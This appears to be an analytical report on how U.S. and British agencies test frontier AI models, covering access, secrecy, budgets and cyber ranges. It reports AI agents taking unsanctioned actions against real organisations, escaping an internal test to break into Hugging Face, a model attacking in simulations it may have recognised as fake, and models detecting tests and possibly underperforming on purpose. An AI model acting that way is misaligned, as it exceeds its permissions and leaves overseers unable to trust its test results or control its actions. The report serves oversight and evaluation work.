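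A bigger doubt is whether Astra knew the setting was fake. It often considered the possibility and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation. But UK AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from another developer had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting out of bounds.

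Testing with safeguards off, so that the model would not refuse to hack, also produced the most worrying British result on raw ability. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network, in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI had spent five months building the network and had expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution, including that nobody was actively defending the network and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Even so, the finding led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

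### The companies' case for limits

Companies have good reasons to be careful about access, and UK AISI gave them one in July 2026. It had given several models a hacking exercise with the classifiers off and a live internet connection, so that they could work as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, Civil Service World reported. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. OpenAI noted that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely.

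Before handing over another unprotected model, a company could reasonably ask what an agency has changed. In October, UK AISI described new security measures and the work that remained. Its September test of Astra had avoided the danger by simulating everything, but this made the test somewhat less realistic.

Theft is another worry. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the company's safeguards, and each extra copy gives thieves another target. OpenAI began encrypting Astra's checkpoints and tightening access to them inside the company, so it would be unlikely to want a copy on a government server with weaker protection.

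Trade secrets are harder to contain, because testers remember what they see. A company that opens its records may also reveal misconduct or negligence, which a court could later compel the testers to disclose. This legal risk is probably greater with a government tester, since its findings could reach another agency with the power to sue or prosecute. Finally, testing takes up the time of skilled employees who would otherwise be working on the next model.

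Charnock and colleagues reply to most of these points with measures that other industries already use:

- To protect trade secrets, the company can vet the testers, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work, and restrict what they take out of the building. A contract can make them wait before joining a competitor.
- To limit legal and reputational risk, the two sides can agree beforehand how they will publish findings, remove sensitive details and respond to a court order.
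- To save time, they can start from a standard contract, and the company can appoint one person to deal with the testers.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the testers, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. For information too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyze or summarize it and pass on only the conclusions. The testers would then have to trust an AI system, which is a drawback when their job is to check AI systems. Both papers also rely on precedent, since companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their networks.

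Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The company would load its model, the agency would load its secret questions, and each side would receive only the results both had agreed to release. This suits classified testing, where the government is as reluctant to reveal its questions as the company is to reveal its model. It works less well for open-ended investigation, because a tester who gets a surprising answer may need to look at something the agreement does not cover.

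The objection about theft is strong when an agency wants its own copy of the weights, but much weaker when testers are willing to work on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work allows stronger physical security than remote testing, even though the testers see more. A company that refuses deep access on security grounds should therefore explain why it can't offer that access in its own building.

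### Testers inside the company

Charnock and colleagues call this arrangement an embedded assessment. Independent testers get much the same access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents as its own employees, and they usually work in its offices. This is the deepest access yet proposed in detail for frontier AI. Testers can also examine models that the company uses internally but does not submit for testing, which Haven's questions do not cover. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal work.

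METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about.

The next assessment came after OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and, in July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The material was so extensive that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working on site therefore does not guarantee that testers can examine the models and data they need.

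In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed only general support, which is much weaker than a commitment.

Charnock and colleagues have suggested that under such a promise, testers would cover three areas: how the company monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. Testers would be present continuously and have the same access as employees who do similar work. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to give the testers a specific reason. That rule would be especially useful to anyone judging an agreement, because a refusal without a reason would plainly break it. Charnock and colleagues also mention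 practical proposals from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, and from the research group Transluce on technical priorities and methods to pilot.

Two short visits provide encouraging but slight evidence that embedding works. It is also unclear what the pledges will do for government testing. They cover access for independent evaluators, who need not include CAISI or UK AISI, and nonprofits made both visits so far. In the precedents that Charnock and colleagues cite, such as nuclear power, banking and meat production, government inspectors have a legal right to enter, but a government would currently have to ask for the same access to an AI company in a testing agreement.

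### Questions to ask about access

Readers can usually answer some of the following questions from a system card or an agency's report. One bad answer may have an innocent explanation, but several suggest that the testers saw too little for a clean result to be reassuring.

- Which version did the testers have? A model already on the market is the clearest sign of thin access. If they had an earlier version, it matters what the company changed afterward. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. New safeguards leave a finding about the model's underlying ability intact. Further training might not.
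- Which safeguards were off? "Reduced safeguards" could mean that the company had switched off one filter while the model went on refusing. It's also a bad sign if the testers never had the protected version, because then they can't say whether the safeguards work.
- Could the testers read the model's reasoning? Look for missing portions, or for access that began partway through the testing.
- Could they compare the model with its predecessor on equal terms? Apollo had to compare how often Astra wrote about being tested with the figure for GPT-5.5, because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.
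- Did they finish? A late handover often shows up as a short testing period or a list of tests that the agency could not complete.
- What did the company refuse to provide, and why? A report that mentions no refusals may mean that the company agreed to everything, or that the testers asked for very little.
- Does the company have a more capable model in internal use, and has anyone outside seen it?

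## Transparency toward the public and legislators

Haven's question about transparency leaves out the public, but anyone outside the agency needs published information to judge an agreement on any of the four criteria. If CAISI has excellent access to a model but publishes no details, a careful reader can't give it more than a 1 for practice.

An agency or a company can publish four separate things:

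- **The terms** of the agreement. Without them, nobody outside can tell whether a party has broken a promise.
- **The fact that a test took place**, including which version of which model the agency tested, and when. This shows whether the agreement is in use.
- **The method**, such as the kinds of task, the number of attempts and the safeguards that were off. Other experts need it to judge how far to trust a result.
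- **The result**, which customers, network defenders and legislators can act on.

An agency can publish some information about its testing without publishing all of it. For example, it can describe a test without releasing the questions, or confirm that it tested a model without releasing the score.

### The American record

NIST has never published the terms of the 2024 memoranda, so even simple facts are open to dispute, such as which earlier agreements CAISI had renegotiated by May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies them as the two agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but only the documents could confirm this.

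Results also went unpublished well before 2026. In October 2024, NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise in which about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter said the aim was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and NIST declined to comment. A former NIST employee said releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too. The exercise was not part of a testing agreement, but NIST also houses CAISI.

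NIST's announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI went online on May 5, 2026, and was gone by May 11. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that visitors that afternoon got an error message and that the link later took them to CAISI's website. That site had general information but none of the specifics, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

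In June, unnamed sources said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. This is plausible because NIST had called CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing in the announcement, and the order then gave the leading roles to other agencies. It is unclear whether the department ever restored the page, but the wording survives in copies made on the day.

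The same article reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models for the government's own use. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported the same in July, citing two sources familiar with CAISI's work.

In August the White House finished the voluntary framework that the order required and kept it private too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said the White House had no plans to publish the text and would give the details only to companies in the process. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those companies. At the end of October the government was still withholding the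 text from Protect Democracy.

The administration chose to keep the framework secret. The executive order classifies the process for measuring cyber capabilities and the threshold for a covered model, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires the White House to publish it.

That decision disadvantages those outside the process. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), while a smaller developer can't find out how the government would protect its trade secrets if it submitted a model. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Allied governments don't know whether they can qualify as trusted partners with early access.

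### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published far more about models from Chinese companies, which have no agreement with it. In autumn 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

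Two more evaluations appeared after the reported halt. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report, is dated July 8 but probably came out later, because it includes a company valuation from July 17. On July 23, CAISI and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated on August 12. Either the halt never applied to Chinese models or officials made an exception for them.

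These reports show that the agency was still publishing research in the summer. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* later said it had stopped, which may have been accurate by November, when the article appeared. Even in the autumn, some of the agency's work reached the public through a partner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that in October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the agency, along with Scale's own findings from about 30 frontier models.

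The GLM-5.2 report also includes results for American models, but only for comparison. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. The text of the joint assessment of Kimi K3 is less specific, giving averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them.

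An appendix to the GLM-5.2 report is the best public evidence of what CAISI receives from its American partners. In its capability tests, CAISI used the three American models with "system-level" safeguards disabled, meaning protections outside the model, such as classifiers. It tested no version without the model's own refusal training. NIST's May announcement had mentioned "reduced or removed safeguards" without explaining the phrase. In this comparison, at least, it did not mean helpful-only models.

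There are innocent reasons for publishing more about Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan tells CAISI to evaluate them and, where appropriate, publish the results. CAISI could also download the weights of GLM-5.2 and run the model on servers it controlled, so it did not have to promise confidentiality to get access.

But the choice of what to publish also suits the government. Lutnick said of the DeepSeek evaluation that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." These reports mostly use the American models as the standard that a Chinese model fails to meet. A high score on a hacking test looks like a national success in that comparison, yet it also indicates how much damage the model could do if its safeguards failed. Similarly, the American models' 8 percent compliance with malicious requests looks good beside DeepSeek's 94 percent, but in a report about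 the American models alone, it would have been a problem for their developers to explain.

Readers can therefore learn from the reports which country is ahead, but not whether CAISI found anything in a partner's model that the company ought to fix. Company documents don't make this clear either. Transformer noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have reported problems that the companies left out.

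Politics may also limit what CAISI publishes about Chinese models. Its 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on propaganda or censorship. Nobody has publicly explained the omission, and the cause could be a shortage of time or staff rather than politics.

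### Questions from Congress

Legislators need some of the same information as the public, but the government can show them classified material in private. It may therefore have good reason to withhold a document from the public but not from a congressional committee.

At least one senator asked about the missing reports before August 2026, the date the Associated Press gave for Congress's questions. On June 30 Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) has the full letter. Budd argued that open findings help outside researchers and AI companies and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. His reasons all concerned American competitiveness, so legislators can support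 publication without wanting tighter regulation.

Five Democratic senators sent a broader letter on August 3 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked which standards, legal powers and officials determine whether the government restricts a model, and whether independent experts can take part in the testing. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This format is sensible because it makes the administration separate information that must stay secret from information it would merely prefer to withhold.

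The senators' main example was a June 12 Commerce Department order requiring Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the last restrictions on June 30. The senators wrote that officials had later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak finding. Without seeing the finding or the standard behind the decision, outsiders could not judge whether the government had overreacted.

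On August 5, Republican senator Jim Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent after several incidents involving unreleased models, according to *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He wanted the administration to consider how to get a better view of such models. He was concerned about gaps in the government's own knowledge, which a public report would not fix.

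Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, put the most direct questions to Lutnick on August 13. He asked for the specific justification for removing the documents about the testing agreements and for blocking CAISI's assessments. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He set a deadline of September 1 for answers.

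It is unclear whether any of the four letters received an answer. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the agency.

Congress may soon have more leverage. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes many investigations promised by incoming committee chairs, including into AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. A committee with subpoena power can demand the memoranda and the framework. The exemptions that the government cited against Protect Democracy restrict what the public can obtain under the Freedom of Information Act, but they don't authorize agencies to withhold records from Congress. The administration could still resist on other grounds, and a committee that obtained the documents might have to keep them secret.

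### British practice

The British government has published its memoranda with Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so anyone can see how vague they are. Readers can criticize the phrase "priority technical access" in the British text, but they can only guess whether the American memoranda are firmer.

The difference is greater for results. UK AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks even though OpenAI is a partner. In December it disclosed that two OpenAI models had passed its hardest hacking test, as AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. It has also disclosed its own mistakes, including the hacking tests that went wrong in July.

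UK AISI sometimes announces a test in advance too. In July it published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, explained why it had chosen those two, and said it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis once the weights were public. Advance notice makes it harder for an agency to quietly drop an awkward test, because people can ask what happened to it.

British disclosure still has gaps. UK AISI decides which results to publish, and outsiders have no complete list of its tests to compare them with. Some of the most useful details about its access to Astra, such as the fact that it lacked summaries of the model's reasoning, appeared in OpenAI's system card.

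The United States contributes to openness about testing methods in general. It belongs to an international network of testing institutes that completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Readers can use such guidance to help assess a published test, but they can't tell from it whether CAISI followed the guidance in an unpublished one.

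### Which secrets are justified

The danger of helping attackers is a strong reason to withhold the details of some results. If testers find a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, they should share it only with the company. Even a report that a particular safeguard is weak could attract attackers while the company is working on a fix. But this danger rarely justifies withholding the overall result permanently. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software. Z.ai can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic can add protection to a model that runs on its own servers. If CAISI can safely publish such a result for an open model, it should usually be able to do so for an American partner's model after a delay for repairs.

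Agencies also have to protect their test questions. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company kept the DualChem data private because models can "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the familiar questions without having the general ability. This justifies hiding the questions, but not the whole method. Scale still disclosed how many questions there were, what they covered and who had reviewed them. CAISI likewise described its private tests in the GLM-5.2 report, including one made up of 30 malicious requests, without printing their contents. There is a stronger case for keeping the cyber threshold classified, since a developer who knew it could adjust a model to score just below it.

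Trade secrets can justify delaying the announcement that a test took place. Competitors might use the model's name and the date to predict its launch, though news that CAISI had received an unnamed company's next model would reveal little. This reason mostly no longer applies once the model is on sale. OpenAI already describes UK AISI's work in its system cards, so it evidently doesn't think such tests need to stay secret indefinitely. Technical details about how a company built a model may need protection for much longer.

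The most difficult objection to publishing results is that the agreements are voluntary, so a company that expects every bad result to make headlines may share less, or share it later. The UK offers some evidence against this. UK AISI published its unflattering result on GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI still gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the December announcement. This evidence covers only one company over a few months, and CAISI might have less to offer in return for access. An agency could reduce the risk by letting the company correct factual errors and add a response before publication, as long as the company could not veto the report.

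These arguments do little to justify keeping the terms secret. The parties write the terms before anyone has found a weakness, and a deadline for handing over a model or a procedure for handling a finding contains no attack instructions. NIST published a template agreement for its AI consortium in 2023, so it has no general rule against releasing such terms. A clause about where the agency stores a model's weights could help a thief, but the agency can black out that clause and publish the rest.

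## Expertise of the testing agency

Testers need the skill to use the access they get, so an agency needs several kinds of technical capacity:

- People who can build and run tests. They write the scaffold, the program through which a model uses tools and issues commands. A poor scaffold makes a model look less capable than it is.
- Subject specialists. A programmer can count how many chemistry questions a model answers correctly, but it takes a chemist to judge whether the answers would help someone make a weapon.
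- Computing power. Models often achieve more when they can work for longer, so an agency that stops them early will underestimate them.
- Secure facilities, to protect both the company's model and the government's secrets.
- Tests hard enough for current models. If every model gets full marks, nobody can tell which is the most dangerous.

### Money, staff and leadership

AP reported CAISI's budget in November 2026 and put it at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The British figure in the table comes from an opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, and is roughly consistent with that ratio. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the additional British funding.

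| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About £66 million |
| Prospect of more | OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase its funding | An additional £120 million, announced in October 2026 |
| Leadership in November 2026 | The head of NIST doubles as acting director | Two directors |
| Help from security agencies | TRAINS Taskforce, NSA | National Cyber Security Centre |

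Pay is a problem for both agencies, especially CAISI. Haven's 2024 figure for leading private researchers is nearly $1 million a year. At that rate, CAISI's entire budget would pay about ten people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI therefore depends on specialists who will accept much less than they could earn elsewhere.

CAISI has also lost people. AP called the agency "tiny" and reported departures, but didn't say how many people had left or remained. Chris Fall, who became director after his predecessor was dismissed in April, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. If they go, CAISI will probably lose some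 of their time and experience. At UK AISI, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors at the end of November.

These comparisons are still weak evidence of how well either agency can test a model. CAISI spends part of its budget on writing guidelines and representing American interests abroad, and UK AISI awards research grants, so the gap in spending on testing may be larger or smaller than the gap in total budgets. Head counts have a similar flaw because they count a policy adviser the same as someone who can write a working attack on a browser.

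A published result is stronger evidence, since an agency can't produce a good one unless its people, access, computing and tests all work together. Money is also a poor guide, because even an agency with little of it can afford to run a good test many times, but may not have the people to build one. A typical run on Zero Energy, the simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into 12 times, cost $168, according to Help Net Security, so all 12 would have cost about $2,000. Building the network took five months.

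### Help from the security agencies

CAISI can borrow some of the specialists it can't afford. They come from other agencies, partly through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Government specialists mainly contribute knowledge that ordinary testers lack. A weapons specialist knows which stage of making a pathogen amateurs usually fail at, and can tell whether a model has solved that stage or only repeated textbook material. An intelligence officer knows which techniques hostile hackers already use, and can tell whether a model would add to them. In classified facilities, these specialists can ask a model questions that they could never send to a company's servers.

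It is harder to tell how much of this help CAISI receives, because NIST did not say how much time the borrowed experts spend on it. They have other jobs, and commenting on a test takes much less work than building one. The NSA is expert at breaking into networks, but its process under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capability, so it doesn't make up for a lack of expertise in biology or chemistry.

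In one publicly disclosed British example, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the security architecture of Zero Energy. UK AISI got a more realistic test, and the public could see what each agency had done.

### The 32-step network attack

UK AISI's best-documented measure of hacking ability is a cyber range called The Last Ones. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practice attacks. The Last Ones has about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring its surroundings to taking over the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

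In the main tests, each model gets ten attempts and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI records how many attempts reach the end and the average number of steps the model completes.

The Last Ones range tests whether a model can complete a chain of attack steps. A capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, usually tests one skill in isolation. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025. Yet it finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts, because getting stuck at any step prevents a model from completing the attack.

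A simple calculation shows how sensitive the number of completions is. Suppose that a model has the same independent chance of success at each step. To finish 30 percent of its attempts, it must succeed at about 96.3 percent of the steps it tries, and to finish 60 percent it needs about 98.4 percent:

0.963³² ≈ 0.30  and  0.984³² ≈ 0.60

Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can retry them, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show why completions can stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly. The average number of steps completed gives an earlier warning. Claude Opus 4.6 had never finished the range, but it was already getting halfway through.

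| Model | Results published in 2026 | Full completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The May results come from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of progress. If both versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, a difference at least that large would have appeared by chance more than a third of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). A second range, Cooling Tower, adds evidence of improvement. The newer version completed this simulated attack on industrial equipment in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed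 it.

Completing The Last Ones shows that a model can take over a small, poorly defended network once it has been given access. The test has a built-in route to the end, has no defenders, and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore said in April that it could not be sure Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### CAISI's comparable results

The closest American result comes from the same range. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole range once, about three months after UK AISI reported the first completion by any model. This finding was useful because anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can use it without the developer's supervision.

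The joint test is good evidence that CAISI can work with a demanding range, but it doesn't show that CAISI could have built one. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a better idea of what it can do alone. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

Some of the difference came from tests that CAISI had built or that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro was five percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and 16 points behind on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language. DeepSeek may have prepared its model for the public test, or PortBench may be harder. Either way, CAISI's test gave readers information that was not in DeepSeek's report.

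CAISI also has a sound method for combining scores from tests of different difficulty. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI's estimate of a model's ability accounts for task difficulty, so CAISI can compare a model that took mostly hard tasks with one that took easier ones. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and each additional 200 points of ability triples its odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

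This is competent work, but CAISI has not publicly shown the same competence in much of its remit. The science questions in the V4 Pro evaluation measured general knowledge and reasoning, not whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. NIST says CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but that number doesn't measure their quality.

### Models that outgrow the tests

Even a rich agency struggles to keep its tests hard enough. UK AISI has a set of narrower cyber tasks, the longest of which would take a human expert about 12 hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and also on the sixth when testers removed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI keeps that limit partly so that models fail often enough to be compared, though it knows the limit makes them look weaker.

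A test can hide large differences between models once several of them score near the maximum. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that a later version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks, but that many of the tests people first used to compare the two were too easy to show the difference.

The Last Ones became much less useful as a test within months. By the July assessment, four publicly released closed models had completed it, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. UK AISI had begun building harder ranges. One of these, Zero Energy, has separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, with no planted route between them. The models started without login credentials and had to obtain the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the research domain.

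Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Success rates went from zero to 100% with no stage in between, so they can't distinguish the two Astra models. Only speed and cost still can. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours.

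More money would not easily solve this problem, because models improve quickly while cyber ranges are being built. In February UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend. If a range takes five months to build, models can handle tasks about twice as long by the time it is ready. More money would let UK AISI build several ranges at once and design them for more capable future models. But someone also has to measure how long humans need for the new tasks, and money doesn't shorten the wait when a task takes an expert three weeks.

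Adding defenders to the tests should help. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests in which defenders can detect and counter an attack, but warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive. UK AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy and to test models from outside and inside the network. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also says the agency will test other companies' models.

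A test that has become too easy can still show that a model is dangerous, but not how dangerous it is or whether the next model is more so.

### Models that recognize a test

A harder problem arises when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares frontier models with software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. An expert can check the formula behind such software if its owner discloses it. Rost argues that disclosure is not enough for a frontier model that detects and adjusts to an evaluation, even if the overseer can examine its weights and training records.

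Rost takes the claim that models can detect tests from earlier research and does not test any models. Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra provide more direct evidence. Astra often mentioned being tested, which led Apollo to discount its low rates of misbehavior. Apollo found those remarks by reading the model's reasoning, which suggests that Rost is slightly too pessimistic about access. Still, reading the reasoning could not show how Astra would have behaved outside the tests.

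A model that recognizes a test can distort some results more than others. It can fail a hacking test on purpose, but it can't break into Zero Energy by pretending, so a high score for ability is trustworthy even if the model knew about the test, while a low score may not be. Tests of what a model chooses to do are more vulnerable, because a model might behave well only when it suspects it is being watched, or might break rules because it believes the situation isn't real.

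The most convincing setting for a test is a real one, but UK AISI's July incident showed how dangerous that is. Testers can instead make simulations more convincing. UK AISI used a simulation tool called Petri for the test described in its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), and Astra spotted flaws in the simulation. Better tools will reduce such flaws, but more capable models will probably get better at noticing those that remain, so spending more may only keep the problem from growing.

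### Ways to find more expertise

Higher pay would help an agency that is short of specialists. A government is unlikely to match $1 million salaries, but it may not have to, since few other employers can offer access to both classified information and several companies' unreleased models. Higher pay would help less at an agency that keeps losing its leaders, because specialists who turn down much larger salaries need some assurance that the work will continue.

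Companies could also lend staff to the agency. An engineer who helped build a model knows how to get the best performance out of it, which testers need to do. But the engineer expects to return to the company and may hesitate to embarrass it. If the engineer tested a rival's model instead, the rival would have to trust a competitor with its secrets. Company staff are therefore better suited to building general testing tools than to judging results. Specialists from universities or other government agencies raise fewer of these problems.

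Some companies are offering computing resources rather than staff. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reported that a new British biosecurity initiative, separate from UK AISI, would receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. With this kind of support, a testing agency could run many tests, but it would still need its own specialists to design them.

Contractors have already proved useful. UK AISI credits the security company SpecterOps with designing and building the cyber ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks, in a statement published in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. Few governments employ many penetration testers, so hiring a company that does makes sense. But SpecterOps also offers its ranges, including dozens of ready-made scenarios, to AI companies, so an agency should commission tests that developers can't buy. It should also keep enough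 skilled staff to check the contractor's work.

Private auditors could conduct whole evaluations, but an AI company that hires them can restrict what they see or stop using them, as AP pointed out. The agency could avoid this by choosing and paying the auditors itself. However, Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most limited kind of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so CAISI's entire budget would buy only about 16 to 33 a year. Many auditors would also lack the clearances for classified work.

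A small budget is probably best spent on permanent staff who can design tests and interpret results, with contractors building many of the tests. An agency that also contracts out the interpretation will struggle to tell whether the contractors' work is good.

### Signs of a capable agency

An agency with little expertise can still publish an impressive-looking report by running public tests and confirming what the company has already announced. A capable agency usually leaves some of these signs:

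- It reports something that the company had not, or reaches a different conclusion. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro differed from the developer's by about six months.
- It uses tests that the developer has never seen, and describes them well enough for other experts to judge.
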